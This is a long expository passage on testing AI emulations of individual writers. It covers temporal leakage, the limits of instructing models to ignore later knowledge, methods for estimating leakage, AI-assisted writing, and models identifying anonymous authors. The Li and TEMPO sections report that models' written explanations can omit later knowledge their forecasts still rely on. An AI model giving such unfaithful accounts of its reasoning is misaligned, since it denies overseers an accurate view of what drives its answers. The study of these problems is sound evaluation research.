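Live web search can also expose a model to later writing, even if its training ended early enough. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 questions about public events, with each filter set to the day the question opened. For 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page still contained major information from after that day. For 41% and 55% respectively, a page gave the answer outright.

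Some sites had updated old pages, and others displayed the wrong date. Some old articles appeared beside links to recent news, just as an economist's 2019 blog post might appear beside a list of the latest essays. A page could also reveal the answer by leaving something out, as when a timeline of US–Iran conflict up to 2025 mentioned no war. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching copies of the web saved before the cutoff.

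Even a fixed archive may let in later information. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) notes that the program that searches for relevant passages must also have stopped training before the test date. A program trained on later text could have learned that the economist now connects wealth taxes with housing, and so pick out old passages on housing. That choice of passages seems a weaker clue than the essay itself.

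### Why subtracting the generic model isn't enough

The generic model had the same training, so subtracting its score removes any leakage that helps both models equally. But the emulation's prompt usually names the person, and the name can bring out what the model memorised about them. The measured gain is then

measured gain = honest gain + (leakage in the emulation − leakage in the generic model)

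Suppose that without leakage the emulation would get 55 of 100 questions right and the generic model 50. If the economist's name helps the emulation recall 12 more answers, while the generic model, whose prompt omits the name, recalls only 2 more, the scores become 67 and 52. The emulation's advantage then appears to be 15 points instead of 5.

Some evidence from fictional characters suggests that names matter. In *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, Peng and Chen (2026) replaced the character's name in the prompt with a placeholder. On a five-point scale for consistency with the character, GPT-4o's average fell from 2.88 to 2.79. The changes for two other models were smaller and not statistically significant, and one was a slight improvement. However, Peng and Chen left other names in place, so a model playing Harry Potter could still guess its character from mentions of Ron and Hermione.

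A useful extra baseline would be a model that receives the person's name but none of their writing. Its advantage over the generic model shows how much the training data about the person helps. Some of that help comes legitimately from early publications. Subtracting it from the emulation's advantage therefore measures only what the archive adds, which may be much less than all the information the emulation has about the person. Hiding the name from the emulation is less reliable, because a few pages by a famous author may be enough to identify them.

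### Telling a model to ignore what came later

The easiest remedy would be to instruct the model to use only knowledge from before the holdout date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* on 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The outcomes of 201 questions became known before the earliest training cutoff of the nine models tested, so every model could have learned them. The outcomes of the other 276 became known after the latest cutoff.

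The researchers asked each model for a probability, with and without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. They also varied whether the model answered directly or reasoned step by step first. They ran each question three times per condition and averaged the answers. The score was the Brier score,

(p − y)²

where p is the predicted probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

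If the instruction worked, the models should have done about equally well on both sets of questions. It closed only 48% of the gap. The remaining advantage on the earlier questions was as follows:

| Models | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary models | 0.064 | 0.067 |
| Three models trained to reason at length | 0.086 | 0.097 |

The paper isn't entirely consistent about the size of the gap. Its opening overview gives scores of 0.13 on earlier questions with the instruction and 0.26 on later ones, which would mean the instruction had much less effect. But the models had a clear advantage on the earlier questions in both sets of figures.

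Difficulty alone doesn't explain why the models did worse on the later questions. Their average score (lower is better) rose from 0.11 on the earlier set to 0.24 on the later one, while human forecasters' scores rose only from 0.232 to 0.243. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, scored 0.204, although it did slightly better than DeepSeek on questions that neither could have seen.

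Reading the models' reasoning wouldn't have exposed most of this. With the instruction in place, an automatic check found no reference to later information in about 98% of the explanations. In one of the exceptions, Gemini 2.5 Flash forecast with certainty that a new country would join NATO in 2023, citing ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments that it should have ignored. More often, the explanation referred to historical patterns, yet the forecast was suspiciously accurate.

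The instruction fails because it changes what the model writes without undoing its training. A model doesn't keep a separate, dated record of each thing it learns. Training on thousands of articles about an election result also changes the model's associations with the candidates, parties and issues, and the model can't remove that influence on request.

The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events are harder to suppress. If so, the instruction would work worst for well-known thinkers whose changes of mind are widely discussed. Newer models may follow it better, but reasoning models did worse in this test.

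### Estimating leakage from the scores

If leakage can't be prevented, researchers may still be able to estimate how much it raises a score. The usual check compares performance before and after the training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check can suggest leakage where there is none. They tested five leading models only on questions resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions.

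A model legitimately knows more about the world just after its cutoff than about the world a year later, because its background knowledge is less out of date. Leakage also makes a model look better on older questions. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate the two effects, no matter how many questions are asked. They propose two ways to get the extra information needed.

The first method compares performance on writing from before and after the model's training cutoff. Background knowledge should go out of date gradually, but the model can't have memorised answers from after the cutoff. A sudden drop in performance at the cutoff is therefore evidence of leakage.

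The second uses another model whose training ended before any of the test questions were resolved. Suppose the model being tested scores 70% before its cutoff and 60% after it, while the clean model scores 58% and 54% on the same questions. The estimated leakage is

(70 − 60) − (58 − 54) = 6 points

and the corrected score for the earlier questions is 64%. This works only if the two models' honest performance declines at the same rate. A control too weak to benefit from fresh background knowledge makes leakage look larger than it is.

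To test the methods, Zhang and Stadie planted leakage. They trained two copies of one model on the same 95 million tokens, including news-style documents about forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. The copies did equally well on questions without such documents. One document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. Using the first method, they found a drop of 0.052 at the right date in the leaked copy, compared with 0.012 in the other. The 0.052 drop was about twice the true average effect of 0.024, partly because the planted documents also made the leaked copy's later forecasts worse.

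A vague memory can do most of the damage. If leaked knowledge moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth, the remaining error is 1 − w times its original size. The Brier score squares the error, so the share of the score that disappears is

1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

With w = 0.5, this is 0.75. Going halfway to the right answer gives three-quarters of the benefit of having memorised it.

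Leakage wasn't always large. Four leading models showed no significant drop at their own cutoffs when compared with models from other companies, though the tests could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11. A comparison among OpenAI's models found a drop of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124), but only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff.

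### Dating each claim in an explanation

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, examine the reasons a model gives for a prediction. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the explanation into single claims.
2. Find the earliest date on which each claim could have been publicly known.
3. Rerun the model with different subsets of the claims to estimate how much each one moves the prediction.
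4. Calculate the share of the total influence that comes from claims dated after the cutoff set for the test.

If three claims have influences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the second is too recent, the leaked share is 30%. The third step uses Shapley values, which average a claim's effect over every possible order of adding the claims. Calculating them exactly for 20 claims would mean evaluating more than a million subsets, so the researchers estimate them from a sample. The method still takes a lot of computation, because it also has to search for dates.

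The researchers tried it on three models instructed to respect the date. The leaked share was 1.0 to 5.2% on questions whose answers the models could have learned, and 0.2 to 0.6% on questions where they couldn't. They also built a system that removes leaked claims and looks for earlier evidence to replace them. On 100 Supreme Court cases, this roughly halved the leaked share, from 11.7% to 5.9%, and barely changed the accuracy score, which went from 0.815 to 0.818. On ranking companies' stock returns during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, the score fell from 0.704 to 0.613.

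Zhang and colleagues conclude that predictions of court rulings depend little on later knowledge, because the relevant precedents are already available. If so, later knowledge would be less of a problem for tests on justices. But the method checks only the claims a model writes down, and Li and colleagues found that an explanation can be free of later knowledge even when the forecast relies on it. On the stock task, the score after filtering was 0.613, where chance is 0.5. Nobody in December 2019 could have foreseen the pandemic's effects, so this score also suggests that some later knowledge still got through.

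### From events to a person's opinions

All these methods were designed for forecasts of events, which either happen or don't. An essay contains several conclusions, some of them hedged, so a tester adapting the methods to a person's writing would first have to turn each later text into questions with clear answers, such as whether the economist now supports a wealth tax.

When dating claims, the tester also needs to use the date when the public could first have learned that this economist believed wealth taxes are hard to enforce. People have been able to make that argument for as long as such taxes have existed, so dating the argument itself would reveal nothing suspicious.

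Looking for a drop in performance at the training cutoff requires many texts on both sides. One author may publish only ten essays in the relevant year, so testers would have to pool many authors. It would be easier to build a second emulation from the same archive on an older model as a clean control, and check whether the newer emulation's advantage is greatest on texts that could have been in its training data.

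Leakage also matters most on the texts most useful for testing an emulation. The formula above gives the share of the error that leaked knowledge removes, so leakage helps most where a prediction without it would have been badly wrong. In the experiment with planted documents, the benefit of 64 documents was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. For an emulation, the hard cases are changes of mind and unfamiliar topics, so a small average leakage could explain much of its success on them.

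### What it costs to avoid leakage

| Remedy | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test only on texts from after the training cutoff | Waiting for the person to write | Few texts, and the wait starts again with each new model |
| Train a model only on text up to a fixed date | Training from scratch | Existing models of this kind are small |
| Train a model to respect a date | Extra training, dated examples and a separate checker | Penalises only leaks that appear in the answer |
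| Obtain unpublished answers | The person's time | Few answers, and the person must be alive and willing |

The first option, testing on texts written after the model's training cutoff, needs no new technology. The tester should leave some margin after the stated cutoff, because developers give only approximate dates, and should turn off web search. A comparison of several models has to use texts written after the latest of their cutoffs, which can leave very few texts to test on.

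In principle, training a model only on text from before a fixed date keeps the person's later writing out of its training data. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, 2026) describes yearly versions from 2013 to 2024, with up to 4 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens. They score close to other models of similar size on common tests, but they are very small by current standards. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains a separate model for each year on about 100 billion tokens. It also tests how well one model with a 2020 cutoff predicts text from different years, and reports that the predictions get steadily worse for text from after 2020.

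Sorting old text by date takes care because a document can contain words added later. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still produces the words "Digitized by Google". Similarly, a 2015 essay on an author's website may include a correction from 2024.

Small models also make weak emulations. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic*, the benchmark about representing the past, a 13-billion-weight model trained on text up to 1930 scored 20 to 23, compared with 98 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. A modern model with 7 billion weights scored only 25.5, so the early cutoff isn't the only reason for the low scores. If an emulation built on a small model failed to predict a researcher's new argument, the reason might be that the model couldn't follow the subject.

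In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) try the third option, training an existing model to use only evidence from before a given date. For each question, the model writes several answers, each with a list of dated evidence. If any answer uses later evidence, the training rewards each answer only for having fewer such items. Once none of the answers uses later evidence, it rewards accuracy. Across two models and three tasks, this reduced the share of claims with later information from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. Training took about six hours per model and task.

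This method teaches the model not to cite later knowledge, but the model may still use it. On the pandemic stock task, the trained models scored about 0.63, again well above chance. The researchers regard this as genuine prediction, but hidden leakage is at least as plausible. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which rules out most of the strongest models.

Testing against unpublished answers avoids the problem of later writing in the training data, even with the newest models. A 2022 test used ten such answers from Dennett, and writers have since tried something similar with unpublished essays. The person must not have expressed the same opinion in public, and the answers must stay private to be reused.

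### When the later writing is partly a machine's

Even a text that is in no model's training data may be a poor record of its author's thinking. If the person wrote it with an AI assistant, an emulation built on a similar model could match the assistant's contribution and so appear to match the person.

Such assistance is now common in research papers. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) looked for unusual increases in 379 words that language models favour. It estimates that by December 2025, 89% of open-access biomedical papers showed signs of AI writing or editing somewhere in the text. In passages of equal length, the figure was 68% for discussion sections, where authors interpret their results, and 32% for descriptions of methods. Across 2025, the estimate for full papers was 28% in the UK and 85% in South Korea.

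The calculation assumes that human vocabulary would otherwise have followed its earlier trend, but people may have picked up some of these words from chatbots or started avoiding them. The estimate also counts light editing by chatbots, so it doesn't mean that a machine wrote most of these papers.

Programs that detect machine-written text give lower figures. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) reports that the share of computer science papers flagged by one detector, Pangram, rose from 2.7% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2025. For papers that review existing research, the share rose from 7.4% to 43.3%. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) used their own detector on mathematics papers from August 2026 and flagged 23.1% of ordinary prose passages and 17.6% of proofs. They found that Pangram, at its normal settings, detected only about a third of proofs by leading models, so estimates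 depend heavily on the detector. Estimates can also change quickly. *MELD* (2026) reports that the monthly share flagged in one category of AI papers fell from 47% in January 2026 to 30% in June.

Published essays seem less affected, at least in major newspapers. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, flagged AI use in 4.5% of recent opinion pieces in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, compared with 0.7% of the same papers' news articles. Many of the flagged pieces were by prominent guest writers, whom someone might want to emulate. Readers usually can't tell from the article that AI was used, since only seven authors disclosed it in a separate check of 200 flagged newspaper articles.

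This matters more because assistants can change the content of writing as well as the wording. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, some with access to a chatbot. Extensive use of the chatbot led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side. They also had three small models revise 86 student essays from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The models' revisions moved the essays in the same direction, while the students' own revisions were smaller and more varied.

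Even correcting grammar could change the argument. One student concluded that the drawbacks of self-driving cars outweighed the benefits and that perhaps America wasn't ready for them. In Claude Haiku's corrected version, America isn't ready "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages". An emulation that predicted this more hopeful conclusion would have matched the edit rather than the student's own view. The AI conference NeurIPS (2026) gave a similar reason for requiring its position papers, which argue for a view, to be substantially human-written. The organisers warned that AI-generated text can depart significantly from what the authors meant.

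AI assistance raises the emulation's score, but it can also obscure how much the emulation has captured about the person. Suppose an essay makes ten points, all the author's own, and the generic model predicts four while the emulation predicts six. If an assistant instead supplies five of the ten, both models might predict four of the assistant's points, while the generic model predicts two of the author's five and the emulation three. The scores rise to six and seven, but the individual gain falls from two points to one. AI assistance can also overstate the gain. If the archive includes recent essays written with the same assistant, the emulation may learn the assistant's habits and gain an advantage that has little to do with the author.

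AI detectors can't reliably identify the affected texts for removal. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a paper on AI edits to personal narratives, cites evidence that detectors do worse on human writing that AI has revised. It's better to ask authors how they wrote each text and, where possible, to compare the emulation with their first drafts.

Essays from before late 2022 are almost certainly free of chatbot assistance, but any current model may have trained on them. Essays from after the latest training cutoffs avoid that problem but are more likely to include an AI assistant's work. Having the person answer new questions without AI help, and keeping the answers unpublished, avoids both problems. Recordings of unscripted conversations after the cutoff may be the next best option, since people have less opportunity to use an assistant while talking.

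## Writers who tested models with their own unpublished essays

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished column into Claude Opus 4.7, then a new Anthropic model, and asked who had written them. The model named her, though it couldn't have seen the column in training. It also identified her from several other private texts, some in genres she had never published in.

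Although Piper wasn't testing an emulation, her results show how much of a person's style carries over to new topics, and how easily a test of opinions can end up measuring style instead.

The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* reports the guesses of three companies' models:

| Unpublished text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of a column on another country's political television | Piper | Matt Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
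| School progress report | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel, about 500 words | Piper | K. J. Parker | Not given |
| College application essay, 15 years old | Piper | Piper | Not given |

Piper used a private chat mode, and got the same answer to the first passage on a friend's computer and through direct access to the model, so the model probably didn't identify her from her account details. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes similar results from the columnist Megan McArdle. To identify her, Opus 4.7 needed 1,441 words of a romance novel she had started almost 20 years earlier, but as few as 124 words of a eulogy.

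The models' explanations were often nonsense. Claude justified its guess about the film review by claiming that people in effective altruism, a movement Piper is associated with, famously love the film. A model's stated reasons are therefore poor evidence of whether it relied on style, subject or something else.

### A jiu-jitsu move and a day's difference

The programmer Patrick Stevens, who is far less famous, also tried the test. During a chat with Claude, Stevens wrote a passage describing a Brazilian jiu-jitsu move, then gave it to a fresh copy of the model. Stevens says in *Claude knows who you are* that the subject might appear in three throwaway comments in the model's training data. The prompt mentioned that earlier chats had identified the writer, but Stevens couldn't get a correct name from that introduction alone.

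Opus 4.7 succeeded at least 90% of the time on the first day and about 15% the next, and Stevens never found out why. Even 15% would be impressive for a passage this short, but the change shows that it is unsafe to draw conclusions from one afternoon's chats. The next version, Opus 4.8, refused much more often and never named Stevens correctly in the first round of tests.

Readers who commented on the forum copy of *Claude knows who you are* had mixed results with their own writing. One counted four successes and four failures, and thought the successes came from familiar subjects. Another found that the app gave the model the user's approximate location even in private mode. Knowing the location could help a good deal, since one reader's Claude named Stevens only after the reader told it the writer was British.

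The writer Kaj Sotala found that Claude ranked him as the most likely author of each of five of his recent posts, but its other guesses all came from the same online community, including people who wrote quite differently. It also kept attributing another Finnish member's writing to him. The model may sometimes identify a group and then name its best-known member. Similarly, when Piper tested messages from a friend who publishes little, Claude didn't name the friend but guessed two other people from the same private chat channel.

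Each of these informal tests used only a few passages, and people are more likely to post about their successes. The tests also had no fixed list of candidate authors, so their scores can't be compared with chance. Nobody counted how often Claude named Piper as the author of other people's essays, and a model that guessed "Piper" for every fluent policy essay would get all of hers right.

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that answers most of these objections. It used 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 people wrote for a 2020 machine-learning conference, which never published the reviews or the reviewers' names. Without web search or a list of candidates, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of the reviews and Opus 5.5 for 49%. On recent public texts, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it stated a confidence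 of at least 25%.

However, models do identify prolific writers much more often than others. Fable 5.2 identified 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of those by users with none. Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it described as very familiar, and of fewer than 2% of texts by people it described as completely unfamiliar. Piper and McArdle, with their long public records, were among the easiest people to test.

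### Leaving out the name

Removing a person's name from a prompt may do little to hide their identity if the prompt still contains some of their writing. For a writer like Piper, 125 words of her writing can give the model the same information as her name.

A model can sometimes identify an author from a summary of their work. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 information about 34 new language-technology papers. When they gave it five topic keywords and asked it to suggest two researchers who work on the problem, it included one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. When they gave it the full text and asked it to name the author, it was right for 76% of the papers.

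This suggests that the generic model in the benchmark of 217 AI researchers may sometimes have identified a paper's author from the background passage. If so, the benchmark underestimated how much knowing the researcher helps. The models in that benchmark were older and may have been worse at identifying authors, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Before a test, the tester can ask the model to name the author of the material and, separately, to rate how well it knows the person. If the model names the author correctly, the tester should treat the prompt as if it included the name. A wrong answer or a refusal is less informative. In the Reddit test, Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 comments when the researchers used Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 when they accessed the model directly.

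### Recognising a person and predicting their opinion

Recognition starts with a finished text and works back to its author. Prediction starts with a person and a question and has to produce the answer. Suppose a text consists of a position c, written in a style s. By Bayes' rule, the probability that author a wrote it is proportional to

P(a) × P(c | a) × P(s | a, c)

The first term is how likely this author is to have written the text, judged before the model reads it, and it is higher for prolific writers. The second is how likely the author is to take that position, and the third is how likely they are to express it in that style. Predicting someone's opinion depends on the second term, but a model can recognise the author without knowing which positions they tend to take.

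For example, suppose one of two economists, equally likely at the outset, wrote an essay defending a wealth tax. The model has no information about which of them supports the tax, but the essay's style is 50 times as likely to come from the first. It will assign the first economist a probability of 50/51, or about 98%. Before seeing the essay, the same model could only have guessed whether that economist supports a wealth tax.

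Models do seem better at imitating people whose writing they can recognise. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, giving it only the username and the forum. Opus 5.5 then tried to name the user each comment imitated. It succeeded on at least one comment for 45% of the users it knew well and had recognised from their real comments, compared with 4% of those it claimed to know but hadn't recognised. But the same model wrote and judged the imitations, and the researchers didn't check whether the users would have agreed with them.

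Human judges can also accept an emulation's voice without any evidence about its opinions. In one version of Wellyanto and colleagues' chat game about imaginary emergencies, the emulation competed against friends impersonating the author. The judges chose the emulation in 7 of 10 rounds, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.34).

### Readers looking for the real Hanania

The political writer Richard Hanania found that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised him from about 500 unpublished words on the *Iliad*, a subject he had not published on before, and wondered whether it could also imitate him. In *Can AI Replace Me Already?*, he describes writing two short opinion pieces in 2026 and having Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT each write a version of both. Readers then tried to identify the ones he had written.

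| Essay | Readers | Chose Hanania's | Chose Claude's | Chose ChatGPT's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graham Platner's Senate campaign and populism | 613 | 67% | 18% | 16% |
| Housing and the "abundance" movement | 592 | 47% | 38% | 16% |

Readers did better than chance on both essays, since guessing would have been right a third of the time. Using the same rule as for the Dennett line-up, we estimate that readers choosing only between the real essay and Claude's version would have picked the real one about 79% of the time for the first piece and 55% for the second. Two essays are too few to tell which result is more typical.

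Regular readers of Hanania did no better than others, but confidence did predict accuracy. On the first essay, the readers most confident beforehand that they could tell his work from a machine's were right 81% of the time, compared with 48% for those with no confidence. People who chose correctly were also more likely to mention "tells" in their comments. Some may have been good at spotting machine prose without knowing much about Hanania, and that skill wouldn't help them judge whether an emulation had his opinions right.

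The test could hardly have measured whether the models could work out Hanania's opinions, because his prompts supplied them. For the housing essay, he told the models to use the economist Mancur Olson's argument that policies with powerful beneficiaries are hard to reverse. He also told them to describe the abundance movement as a test of that argument, to mention a recent debate among candidates for governor of California, and to conclude that failure would call for a rethink but not necessarily authoritarianism. The models could still add arguments of their own.

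For the other essay, Hanania told the models to mention Platner's scandals but didn't tell them how he felt about the scandals. In his own version, he wrote that Platner's insensitive comments about women who allege sexual assault generally didn't bother him, and some readers picked the real essay partly because of this remark. If he had withheld all of his opinions from the models, readers would have had many more such clues.

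### Four hundred authors and a summary of what to write

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of imitation, also told the models what to write. It used news articles, emails, Reddit posts and blog posts by 400 people. A model received a summary of one text and five other samples by the same author, and had to write the text in that author's style. A program trained to recognise the authors then made five guesses at who wrote the result.

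Several of the models also had to work from the summary alone, which provides the generic baseline that Hanania's test lacks. The figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash show how often the right author was among the five guesses:

| Genre | Summary only | Summary and five samples | The author's real texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 87.7% | 92.2% | 94.9% |
| Emails | 28.9% | 59.6% | 79.8% |
| Reddit posts | 19.1% | 35.6% | 89.7% |
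| Blog posts | 19.6% | 44.3% | 95.5% |

The 92% score for news is weak evidence of imitation, because the model scored 88% from the summary alone, without seeing any of the journalist's writing. Journalists tend to cover particular subjects, so the summary gave the program most of what it needed. The samples raised scores much more for emails and blogs. In news and emails, they closed about 60% of the gap between the summary-only score and the score for real texts, compared with 33% in blogs and 23% on Reddit.

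A second program checked whether each imitation and the original text had the same author. It matched 97% of Gemini's news articles to the original author, but only 21% of its blog posts. Wang and colleagues also ran the imitations through an AI detector, which classified fewer than 55% as human-written in every genre, and often fewer than 20%.

These models are old, but newer ones did no better in a harder test. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) gave six models three product reviews by each of 100 people and asked for a review of a different kind of product in the same person's style. The reviewers had unusually consistent styles, so they should be among the easiest to imitate. A program that measures similarity of style classified 32.5% of Gemini 3 Pro's reviews as the same person's work, and no more than 2.5% of any other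 model's.

Gemini had achieved this largely by copying. With a simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 exact matches to sentences in the samples, compared with 58 between the reviewers' own two sets of reviews. With a prompt that forbade copying, its reviews still contained 690. Gupta and Ishihara had chosen new product categories so that the models would have to transfer a style, but stock phrases such as "happy with this purchase" fit almost any product. An emulation could likewise raise its score on a new political topic by repeating an author's favourite phrases, whatever position it took.

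### Sealing the answer and removing the style

Small changes would turn Hanania's experiment into a test of judgment:

| | Hanania's test | Test of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The author | Writes an essay | Writes an answer and seals it |
| The model receives | The topic, arguments and conclusion | The question |
| The judges read | Essays in their original wording | Positions in neutral prose |
| The judges decide | Which text the author wrote | Which position is closest to the author's |

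The model would still have the person's name or archive, but no hints about this particular answer. The question can't contain hints either. Asking whether the abundance movement tests Olson's theory would reveal half of Hanania's argument. It would be better to ask what it would mean if Democratic states still couldn't build enough housing several years from now, because the emulation would then have to think of Olson itself.

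The author has to write their own essay before seeing the model's version. Hanania also asked Claude for a long article on the Republican Party after Trump, a subject he was planning to write about himself, and invited readers to compare the two later. But he gave Claude reasons for optimism and pessimism, and he read its article before writing his own. If the two articles agree, it may be because Claude influenced him.

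The author can seal an answer by publishing its cryptographic hash, a short string that a program calculates from the text. Changing even a comma produces a different string, so anyone can check later that the author didn't revise the answer after reading the emulation's answer. A very short answer needs some random characters added before hashing, because otherwise anyone could hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matches.

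Mathematicians did something similar in 2026 with First Proof, a test of AI on research problems, by posting their solutions in encrypted form. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, the organisers sometimes couldn't tell how much of a submitted solution came from the AI rather than from mathematicians coaching it. For the second round, they ran the models themselves and had human referees check the answers. The same precaution makes sense for emulations, so an author who knows the sealed answer shouldn't write the prompt or choose among the model's replies.

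Once the author and the emulation have both answered, someone rewrites their answers in plain prose, along with one from the generic model. Judges see the author's position and the other two answers in random order, and choose which of the two is closer to it. If they choose the emulation about half the time, the personal material hasn't helped. Without the rewriting, they could choose the emulation just because it sounds more like the author.

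An ordinary paraphrase may leave too much of the style behind. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to hide the author's style while keeping the content. On reviews that six researchers had contributed, two models' success at naming the author fell from about 41% to 15%. But of 34 stories by authors whom Opus 5.5 knew very well, it still named the author of 27.5 on average, down from 32. It is safer to reduce each answer to its conclusion, its main reasons and any conditions attached. For the housing question, the result might look like this, with invented answers from the two models:

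| Answer | Conclusion | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hanania | Rethink the approach, though not necessarily in favour of authoritarianism | Olson was right that entrenched interests block reform |
| Emulation | Rethink the approach | Voters never wanted more housing |
| Generic model | Give the reforms more time | Building takes years |

The emulation is closer to Hanania's conclusion but gives a different reason, so the judges should score conclusions and reasons separately. Rewriting can also distort an answer, as when an AI grammar correction made a student's view of self-driving cars sound more hopeful. The author should therefore approve the summary of the sealed answer before seeing the others.
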